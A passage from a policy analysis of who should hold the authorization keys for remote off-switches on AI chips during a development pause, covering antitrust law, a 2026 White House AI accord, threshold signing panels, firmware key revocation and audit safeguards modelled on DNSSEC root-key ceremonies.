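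Two Supreme Court cases show that a good motive can do little to protect competitors who act together from antitrust law. In 1978 the court struck down an engineers' society's rule against members competing on price, which the society had defended by arguing that cheap bids would lead to dangerous buildings. In 1990 it ruled against lawyers in Washington who had jointly refused new cases until the city paid more for defending poor people, although they said higher pay would improve their clients' defence.

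A consortium could face different antitrust claims depending on how it used its key. Refusing Buterin's weekly signature, which covers every device, would reduce the whole industry's output, while refusing licences to one customer could lead that customer to claim a boycott. Signing would rarely expose the members to an antitrust claim, so antitrust law, like the fear of ordinary lawsuits, would push them towards keeping the chips on.

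Companies already face this risk. On 12 September 2026 Dario Amodei published an essay calling for the industry to pace its development, and the heads of OpenAI and SpaceX backed the idea the same day. Amodei suggested that AI companies in democratic countries could agree to limit the compute they use for training. Holland & Knight notes that he acknowledged some kinds of coordination would need "government mediation or waivers of antitrust restrictions". AP's *Lawsuit says Anthropic, OpenAI, SpaceXAI and Google made illegal agreement* (2026) reports a lawsuit, filed by 21 September, claiming that the four companies coordinated a slowdown that could have harmed paying subscribers. Nobody has yet proved that such an agreement existed.

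AI companies have asked Congress and regulators for a broad antitrust exemption that would let them coordinate a slowdown, according to Law360's *Trump Admin Calls AI Giants' Exemption Bid 'Moat-Digging'*. They have found little support. Federal Trade Commission chairman Andrew Ferguson said that regulation plus an exemption "sure sounds like moat-digging", meaning it would protect the leading companies from competitors. Mondaq's *AI Safety Collaboration And Antitrust* quotes him alongside current and former officials of both parties who think ordinary safety cooperation is already legal. Hanley and Rao's *How to Govern the Pacing of the AI Frontier* (2026) calls the request a ruse.

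Most antitrust experts in the U.S. Chamber of Commerce's *AI & Antitrust* (2026) also opposed a formal exemption, though many wanted guidance from the agencies. One said industries have a long history of setting anticompetitive standards and calling them safety measures. In *4 Paths To AI Safety Coordination Amid Antitrust Debate*, Miller, a lawyer at Vinson & Elkins, is more optimistic, arguing that companies have more room for joint safety work than the debate suggests.

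These opinions conflict less than they seem to, because most of the cooperation under discussion is milder than turning off chips. Under official guidance from 2014, competitors who share technical information about cyber threats are unlikely to break antitrust law, which probably helps the Frontier Model Forum's information-sharing. But as noted in Mondaq's article, the guidance doesn't settle whether companies may coordinate their output or the pace of development.

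A consortium could ask the Justice Department for a business review letter, in which the department states whether it intends to challenge a plan. Lent and Schwartz (2026) report in *DOJ Revives Business Review Letters, Then Withdraws One* that the department relaunched the letters on 8 July 2026, then on 5 August withdrew one it had issued in 1987, so the protection may not last. A letter also doesn't stop a customer from suing.

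The Defense Production Act might offer stronger protection. Section 708 gives companies a defence against antitrust claims if they act under a voluntary agreement that the government has approved. In 2020 the Federal Emergency Management Agency used it to let competing medical suppliers coordinate during the pandemic. Congress meant the Act to secure supplies for national defence, so the government's lawyers would have to argue that it also covers an agreement to restrict supplies.

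Companies would face less antitrust risk if a public authority decided when the chips should stop and ordered the companies to comply. An official title alone would not protect an industry body. In 2015 the Supreme Court ruled that North Carolina's dental board, which practising dentists controlled, could not claim the state's immunity from antitrust law when it told non-dentists to stop whitening teeth, because the state did not actively supervise it. The case concerned state authority, but a federal body run by AI companies would invite the same suspicion.

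American permission would also not bind other countries. In 2021 the European Commission fined BMW and Volkswagen €875 million for agreeing with Daimler not to compete on cleaning diesel exhaust better than the law required. The carmakers had agreed to hold back a technology, not to fix prices, and a pause would require a similar agreement. A worldwide consortium would need legal permission in Europe and other large markets as well as in the United States.

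### The White House accord

On 29 September 2026 President Trump and the leaders of Anthropic, Google, Meta, Nvidia, OpenAI and xAI signed the White House Accord on Super Intelligence. It is one page long. Trump called it "morally binding", but no court can enforce it, as Hindustan Times' *Multiple AI CEOs met Trump. Only 6 signed his ‘super intelligence’ accord* explains. Each company agreed to four layers of control over its models:

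- internal monitoring of what the models can do and whether they behave as intended
- a team that checks whether the monitoring works
- an independent external auditor or evaluator
- an independent committee of the company's board, which receives the reports

The signers are better suited to a chip pause than the Frontier Model Forum's members because they include both Nvidia and Google, the two chip designers whose cooperation a 90% cut requires. The cut would also need AMD or Amazon, but Lisa Su of AMD and Jeff Bezos of Amazon attended the meeting without signing, as did Satya Nadella of Microsoft.

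Their agreement is much less suitable. It covers the companies' AI models and does not mention licences for chips. The text quoted in The Western Journal's *White House Releases 4-Point AI Accord Signed by Trump and Industry Leaders* begins from the belief that "every company is responsible for developing its own technology safely". That is close to the opposite of a consortium, in which members give up some control over their own products. The signers have no joint organisation that could hold a key, and no procedure by which five of them could restrain the sixth.

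The outside auditors also fall short of independent oversight. According to Business Standard's *US AI accord*, the signers did not set up a common auditor or agree on one testing method. If each company hires its own auditor, one that wants its contract renewed has a reason to be lenient. A key holder's auditor would also need different skills, since it would have to inspect signing devices and records of refused requests as well as AI models.

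Still, the accord could grow into something larger, because the companies promised to meet regularly to set common standards and the text allows for turning the measures into law later. Legislation could add shared auditors, penalties and antitrust protection. *Trump's AI "constitution" crowns day of accelerating ambition* (Basu, 2026) reports that Amodei called the accord only "a start", while Trump's adviser David Sacks treated it as companies already "accepting responsibility" for safety. Building a consortium from the accord would require Amodei's view to prevail.

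CNA's *US administration officials met with signers of AI accord on Thursday* (2026) reports that at a meeting with officials on 3 December, the companies agreed to set up an internal team and hire an external auditor by 31 December, and to have minimum standards for internal controls by 31 January 2027. If they miss these deadlines, there is little reason to trust them with a pause, a voluntary commitment that would cost billions. Meeting the deadlines would show that they can honour cheap commitments, but that is much weaker evidence that they would honour a pause.

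The accord also depends on one government. All six signers are based in the US and made their promises to its president, who has said he doesn't want to "stifle" AI. He could press them to keep chips running during a pause that other countries wanted. Chinese officials, who questioned Nvidia over a kill switch that nobody had shown to exist, would have no reason to accept this group as a neutral key holder.

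### Conflicts that pooling reduces

A consortium would help most with the fear of acting alone. A chipmaker that stopped its chips on its own would lose customers to its competitors, and the danger would continue on their hardware. A joint pause would avoid both problems.

The earlier comparison of a halt's cost with the risk of bankruptcy can include this effect. Suppose, with invented numbers, that a company would lose 10% of its value by halting alone and that its halt would remove only a quarter of the risk of a catastrophe that would bankrupt it. If p is the chance of catastrophe, halting pays for the company only when

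0.25 × p × 100% > 10%,

so only when p is above 40%. If every company halted together, each might lose 6% because none would lose customers to the others, and the halt might remove all the risk. Halting would then pay at any chance above 6%. This is a large improvement, but a public body that counted everyone's losses might still want to stop at 1%.

A joint body also makes it harder for one member to misuse the key against a competitor, because the competitor has a vote. It protects the key better too, since members can split it so that no one company holds the whole secret. A simple way to split it uses a straight line. Suppose the secret is 7, and the line starts at height 7 and rises by 4 at each step, reaching 11 after one step, 15 after two and 19 after three. Each of three members gets one step number and its height. Any two members can draw the line and follow it back to 7, but one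 point alone fits a line from any starting height. Modern methods let members sign with their shares without putting the whole key together.

Even if consortium members split the authorization key, a chipmaker that lost a vote could use its own firmware signing key to remove the licence check, unless the consortium also controlled that chipmaker's firmware updates. The companies behind Caliptra have shown that rival chip companies can develop a security design together, but each still signs the firmware for its own products.

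### Conflicts that remain

The members of a consortium would all still earn money from running chips. The cloud providers' stakes in OpenAI and Anthropic link every one of the Frontier Model Forum's six members except Meta.

Suppose the Forum held a key, each member had one vote, and the five linked companies always voted to keep the chips on. If keeping them on took four of the six votes, Meta could not stop the chips alone. It could do so only if all six votes were required, which would also let any member halt all its competitors. A larger consortium of similar companies would have the same problem, because adding members helps only if some of them would vote no.

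Pooling also creates a conflict between members and outsiders that a single company doesn't have. Competing incumbents could still agree on licence conditions that only large companies can afford, such as expensive audits or a minimum number of security staff. Ferguson's remark about moat-digging applies here. With chip-specific licences, the consortium could also delay a newcomer's permissions while each member blamed the others. A small AI developer that suspected this would have to prove it from records the members controlled, and it might run out of money before a court ruled.

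## Choose a role for industry: exclusion, one signature among several, or technical service only

Designers have to decide what role to give a company or industry consortium. It could stay out, hold one key among several, provide only technical services, or hold a key until a fixed date and then hand it over. Some proposals make a company the sole signer. *Superintelligence Strategy* (2025), by Dan Hendrycks, Eric Schmidt and Alexandr Wang, suggests that AI chips could need periodic authorization "from the compute provider". That might be enough to catch stolen or smuggled chips. In a soft pause, the same arrangement would leave the decision to a company that loses money when chips stop and has to obey its home government.

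### Full exclusion

Full exclusion would bar industry from both signing and delivering licences. A signer with no chips to sell, no shares in AI developers and no competitors has much less reason to misuse the key. Foreign governments would probably accept such a signer more readily than Nvidia or Google.

ICANN has a partial version of this rule for the top key in the system that authenticates internet names. Whenever it uses the key, outsiders called Trusted Community Representatives must take part so that they can watch over the process. They can't be directly affiliated with ICANN, its affiliate PTI, or Verisign, the American company that publishes the list the key protects, according to *Trusted Community Representatives* by IANA, the ICANN function responsible for the key.

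But an excluded chipmaker would still have its firmware signing key, and without an official role it might not have to submit to audits or publish its decisions. The panel would then look more independent than it was.

The answer is to take away the chipmaker's power to change the firmware alone. *Verifying International Agreements on AI* suggests revoking keys to stop a distrusted chip designer from abusing its usual authority to sign updates, and notes that revocation is already a common feature of cryptographic systems. It could work like this:

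1. The chip leaves the factory accepting firmware signed by its maker.
2. Independent reviewers approve a version that contains the licence check and accepts later updates only if the panel has signed them.
3. When the chip installs that version, it burns a fuse that permanently cancels the maker's own key.

The maker could then write a security fix but not release it alone, so customers might wait longer for urgent repairs. Exclusion is a sound choice if the panel can review firmware quickly and competently, but it is mostly a formality if the panel does not control the firmware.

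### One signature among several

Giving a company one key would bring engineering knowledge onto the panel and might persuade the company to cooperate. The company would also resist governments that wanted to halt chips for political reasons. But a company that loses money when chips stop would be a much weaker check on governments that wanted to keep them running.

*Computing Power and the Governance of Artificial Intelligence* (Sastry et al., 2024) points out that requiring several parties to approve a computation could spread power, because nobody could act alone, but could also concentrate power in each party with a veto. A 2-of-3 rule removes the company's veto, but if the company always signs, one public signature is enough to keep the chips running.

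Designers can avoid this by adding the company as an extra signer and raising the threshold by one. Suppose three public bodies work under a 2-of-3 rule. With the company added, the rule becomes 3-of-4:

- If the company always signs, the chips need two of the three public signatures, exactly as before.
- If the company always refuses, the chips need all three public signatures, so one public body could stop them.

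The company could help stop the chips but could not make it easier to keep them running. It might reasonably ask why it should want a seat with so little power, and the designers might ask what the seat adds, since the company could give the panel engineering advice without holding a key.

### Technical service only

Under Petrie's arrangement, the regulator signs the licences and chipmakers only deliver them, so a chipmaker can't approve one by accident.

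Verisign does something similar for the internet's top key. Because that key is too valuable for daily use, Verisign signs the list of top-level names with working keys that expire. Verisign says it prepares a file of the next quarter's public keys a month or two before each signing ceremony and sends it to IANA, which signs it in front of Verisign staff, outside representatives and auditors. Verisign does the routine signing but can't extend its own authority beyond the quarter.

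Embedded off-switches might need about 23,000 signatures a second. A company could help by running the signing servers with a working key that expired every week, while the panel used its own key only to approve each new working key. If the company misused the servers, the panel could cut it off within a week by not approving the next key.

The main danger is that the technicians end up making the decisions, because they prepare the files and busy officials may sign whatever arrives. The chipmaker also knows its firmware far better than any official does. *Flexible Hardware-Enabled Guarantees for AI Compute* would address this by making the security devices fully open source and auditable by every party. The panel also needs its own engineers to check the firmware.

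Licences signed in advance are a less obvious risk. To protect customers from delays, the panel might sign three months of licences and leave them on the company's servers. If a pause began the next day, the company could keep releasing them. Petrie worries about chip owners saving up licences and suggests requiring chips to prove they have used their old ones before the regulator issues more. The panel should likewise give the delivery company only the next period's licences.

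Delivery should also have a backup route, such as the physical drives that *Mechanisms to Verify International Agreements About AI Development* mentions for chips with no internet connection. Under Buterin's scheme, the delivery company would have very little power, because the panel would publish one permission a week for all chips and anyone could copy it.

### Temporary holder with a fixed handover date

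A chipmaker could probably start signing authorizations sooner than a new international body, which states would first have to negotiate, fund and staff. If the danger might arrive within two or three years, a temporary corporate signer could be better than none. The company would sign until a fixed date, when a public panel would take over.

However, handover dates tend to slip. In 1998 the US government set 30 September 2000 as the latest date for ending its oversight of the internet's naming system, and it kept that role until 1 October 2016. That delay did little obvious harm, but a company that earned money from holding the keys would have more reason than a government to judge its successor unready.

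The firmware could enforce the deadline. Suppose each weekly permission has a number, and a chip accepts only numbers higher than the last one it used. The firmware could accept the company's signature on numbers 1 to 104 and the public panel's signature on any number. After two years of operation, the company's key could no longer authorize the chip, even if the company wanted to continue. The panel could practise during those 104 weeks and take over early.

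A time limit on the company's authority works only if the company can't change the limit with a firmware update, so shared control of updates has to come first. The panel also has to be ready to take over when the company's permissions run out. Otherwise every chip would stop, and governments would face strong pressure to extend the company's term before the deadline.

The technical changeover also needs long preparation. ICANN published the replacement for the internet's top key well over a year before the planned switch in October 2026. About a month after publication, 90% of resolvers, the servers that look up internet names, had accepted the new key, according to a Verisign researcher's study reported by LACNIC, the internet address registry for Latin America and the Caribbean. If only 90% of the world's 20.2 million frontier AI chips accepted a new authorization key, about 2 million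 would stop at the handover.

A temporary holder makes sense mainly when the public panel already exists and needs time to prepare. Without a named successor, the deadline would probably slip.

### Three panels compared

The table compares three possible panels of three signers each. For the mixed panel, it assumes that neither public body belongs to the United States.

| | Three US chip companies | One US chip company, two public bodies from different states | Three public bodies from different states, with companies as technicians |
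|---|---|---|---|
| Signatures that keep chips running | 3 under 3-of-3; 2 under 2-of-3 | The same | The same |
| Refusals that stop all chips | 1 under 3-of-3; 2 under 2-of-3 | The same | The same |
| Independent governments involved | 1 | 3 | 3 |
| Governments needed to force the chips to keep running | 1 under either rule | 3 under 3-of-3; 2 under 2-of-3 | 3 under 3-of-3; 2 under 2-of-3 |
| Can a firmware signer bypass the panel? | Yes, for its own chips | Yes, for its own chips | Yes, for its own chips |
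| What if updates also need two panel signatures? | Two companies can do it together | One company and one public body can do it together | Only two public bodies can do it together |

All three panels have the same signature counts, so the counts don't show which panel is better. A panel of Nvidia, Google and AMD would resist government pressure no better than a single signer, and each company could exempt its own chips, so the panel would add almost no restraint.

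The mixed panel is much more independent, but that depends on where the public bodies come from. If one of them were American, the US would have two of the three keys, counting the company's, and under a 2-of-3 rule it could keep the chips running or stop them by itself. Other governments should therefore treat the company's seat as American.

The public panel has the same number of governments as the mixed one and no commercial signer. Adding international organisations would make it stronger, because they usually have legal immunity in their host country, which companies don't. But if the companies kept sole control of the firmware, the public panel would be as easy to bypass as the other two.

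The number of governments also matters because, according to Ansari, whoever can disable chips gains leverage over every country that uses them. He writes that the main objection to remote disablement is therefore political. People have proposed spreading the authority among several jurisdictions, but he found no detailed design for this and no prototype that requires several parties' signatures before a training run starts.

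### When a signer misses a week

A panel can also stop the chips by accident. Suppose each of three signers independently misses one week in 1,000, because of a network failure, an illness or a lost password. Under 3-of-3, the chips run all year only if all three sign in all 52 weeks, which takes 156 signatures without a miss. The chance of at least one stoppage in a year is

1 − 0.999¹⁵⁶ ≈ 0.1445,

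or about 14%. Under 2-of-3, the chips stop only if two or more signers miss the same week. The chance of that in any one week is

3 × 0.001² × 0.999 + 0.001³ ≈ 0.000003,

so over a year it is

1 − (1 − 0.000003)⁵² ≈ 0.00016,

or about 0.016%. On average, the 3-of-3 panel would stop the chips by accident once in about six years, and the 2-of-3 panel once in about 6,400.

The second figure is too optimistic, because the signers' failures wouldn't be fully independent. If 5% of each signer's missed weeks came from a shared cause that hit all three together, such as a supplier outage, the yearly risk under 2-of-3 would be about 0.27%, which is 17 times higher but still far below 14%. Signers should use different equipment, networks and cloud providers to keep shared failures rare.

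Even experts lose keys. Schneier on Security's *IACR Nullifies Election Because of Lost Decryption Key* reports that in November 2025 the International Association for Cryptologic Research, the professional body for academic cryptographers, could not decrypt the result of its own election because one of its three trustees had lost his key. The association had required all three keys so that no two trustees could collude. Heise's *WTF* observes that it evidently thought collusion a greater risk than locking itself out. It reran the election and moved to a rule requiring only two of the three keys.

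The looser rule makes accidents rarer but makes it harder to stop the chips deliberately. Two signers would have to refuse instead of one, and two dishonest signers, or a thief with two keys, could keep the chips running. As an illustration with invented numbers, suppose that in a real emergency each public body independently had an 80% chance of refusing to sign, and each company a 20% chance.

| Panel and rule | Chance of an accidental stop in a year | Chance of stopping the chips in an emergency |
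|---|---|---|
| Three companies, 3-of-3 | 14% | 49% |
| Three companies, 2-of-3 | 0.016% | 10% |
| One company and two public bodies, 3-of-3 | 14% | 97% |
| One company and two public bodies, 2-of-3 | 0.016% | 70% |
| Three public bodies, 3-of-3 | 14% | 99% |
| Three public bodies, 2-of-3 | 0.016% | 90% |
| Three public bodies and one company, 3-of-4 | 0.03% | 92% |

Requiring two of three signatures instead of all three lowers the mixed panel's result by 27 percentage points and the public panel's by only about 9. The looser rule is therefore much easier to justify when none of the three signers is a company.

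A grace period would achieve much the same reliability without loosening the rule. Suppose each signature lasted two weeks and the signers still signed every week. A 3-of-3 panel would then stop the chips by accident only if the same signer missed two weeks in a row. If the misses were independent, the chance in a year would be about

3 × 52 × 0.001² ≈ 0.00016,

the same 0.016% as under 2-of-3. One refusal would still be enough to stop the chips. The price is that a refusal could take up to two weeks to have an effect instead of one, which might be too slow in an emergency unless cloud providers switched off their own chips in the meantime. Petrie suggests licences that last for days, to allow time to restore communications or deliver new licences by satellite link or on storage devices.

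A grace period doesn't help when a key is permanently lost, so under a 3-of-3 rule every signer needs backups and the panel needs a way to replace a lost key. The internet's DNS root key has a much longer margin, because each ceremony usually signs the working keys for three months, according to IANA's *Key Signing Ceremonies*. In February 2020 a faulty safe lock delayed a ceremony for several days without users noticing. But a three-month margin would make a soft pause almost useless in a fast-moving emergency.

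Slowing chips instead of stopping them would also limit the harm from accidents. Ansari mentions a licensing scheme, described by the research organisation RAND Corporation, in which a chip without a valid licence falls to 1% of its normal performance. That would still achieve Buterin's 99% cut, and it might keep a few essential services running.

### Safeguards for each role

| Safeguard | Full exclusion | One signer among several | Technical service only | Temporary holder |
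|---|---|---|---|---|
| Shared control of firmware updates | The panel signs every update, and chips reject the maker's key alone | The same; the company has one vote | The same; the company writes updates but has no vote | The same, from the day the company starts signing |
| Outside audit | Chip designs and factories | Also the company's signing devices and its records of instructions | Also its servers and delivery logs | Also rehearsals of the handover |
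| Published refusals | From every public signer | From the company too, with reasons | The company reports every late or failed delivery | From the company, with reasons |
| Dismissal rules | For public signers only | Named offences, decided by the other signers and an outside tribunal | The panel can end the contract at short notice | The role ends automatically on the date, or earlier for an offence |
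| Sale or failure of the company | The panel gets the firmware source code and the means to sign updates | Also, the company loses its seat at once | Also, a second supplier takes over delivery | Also, the public panel takes over early |

Ansari lists how to handle an unresponsive signer among the open questions. One answer is for a signer that wants to stop the chips to publish a signed refusal, so that the others could tell a refusal from a failure to sign. The others could extend the last permission by a week if a signer stayed silent, but not if it published a refusal. However, anyone who could cut off a signer's communications could turn its refusal into silence, so the rule should allow only one extension in a row.

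Dismissal rules have to stop signers from removing one another for disagreeing. For example, a dismissal could take effect only after 90 days, and a refusal the dismissed signer had already published would stand until then. Replacing a lost key should be much faster, provided the signer asks for it in person.

Certificate authorities, the companies that issue certificates for websites, show what can happen when a trusted company fails or changes owner. In 2011 hackers broke into DigiNotar, a Dutch certificate authority, and issued hundreds of false certificates, including one for Google. The Dutch government, which relied on DigiNotar for its own websites, took over the company's operations, and DigiNotar went bankrupt within weeks. Microsoft delayed blocking DigiNotar's certificates in the Netherlands for a week at the government's request. A government that depended on AI chips might ask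 for a much longer delay.

A company can also change owners without telling the people who depend on it. In 2016 Mozilla, which makes the Firefox browser, found that the Chinese certificate authority WoSign had bought its Israeli competitor StartCom without disclosing it. Mozilla stopped trusting new certificates from both. A key holder's contract should therefore require the company to announce a sale in advance and should end its role automatically if control changes. It should also say that the key belongs to the panel, so that a bankruptcy court can't sell it with the company's other property.

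ICANN offers a practical model for audits. IANA's *DNSSEC Information* links to the scripts, logs and photographs of its key ceremonies, and to outside audit certificates. APNIC's *Signing the root in public* (2025), in which one of the outside representatives explains the procedure, reports that the hardware holding the key never connects to a network and can destroy the key if it detects tampering. An AI panel could copy nearly all of this, but it would also have to publish its reasons for signing or refusing, which ICANN rarely needs to do.

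### Signs that a technician has become the decision-maker

A company hired to deliver licences could gradually gain control of them without anyone changing its contract. An auditor should look for these signs:

- **The officials never reject anything.** The company may simply be sending good files, so auditors should plant errors. If the officials had an even chance of catching each error, five in a row would slip past them only about 3% of the time (0.5⁵).
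- **Licences reach the chips only through the company's servers.** The panel should deliver at least one licence a year by another route to check that it works.
- **The company can release firmware alone "in emergencies".** This is a bypass, however rarely the company uses it.
- **The company supplies both the attestation reports and the list of approved firmware.** Nobody else could then detect an exemption.
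- **Only the company's employees know how to operate the signing equipment.** The officials would be authorizing actions that they couldn't perform or check.
- **No other supplier could take over before the current licences expired.** The panel would have the legal right to dismiss the company but couldn't afford to use it.
- **Chips keep running after the panel has withheld permission, or stop after it has given it.** Either would mean that someone else controls them.

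The last of these is the clearest evidence, but it would appear only during a pause unless the panel held drills. With chip-specific licences, the panel could refuse licences to a random sample of chips for a few hours, with their owners' agreement, and check the electricity meters. The company should not know in advance which chips are in the sample. Buterin's signature covers every device at once, so a drill would have to interrupt all the chips or use a small batch with its own test key. A dishonest chipmaker could write firmware that recognised the test key and behaved properly only during the drill. Briefly halting every chip would therefore be a better test, though few customers would welcome it.
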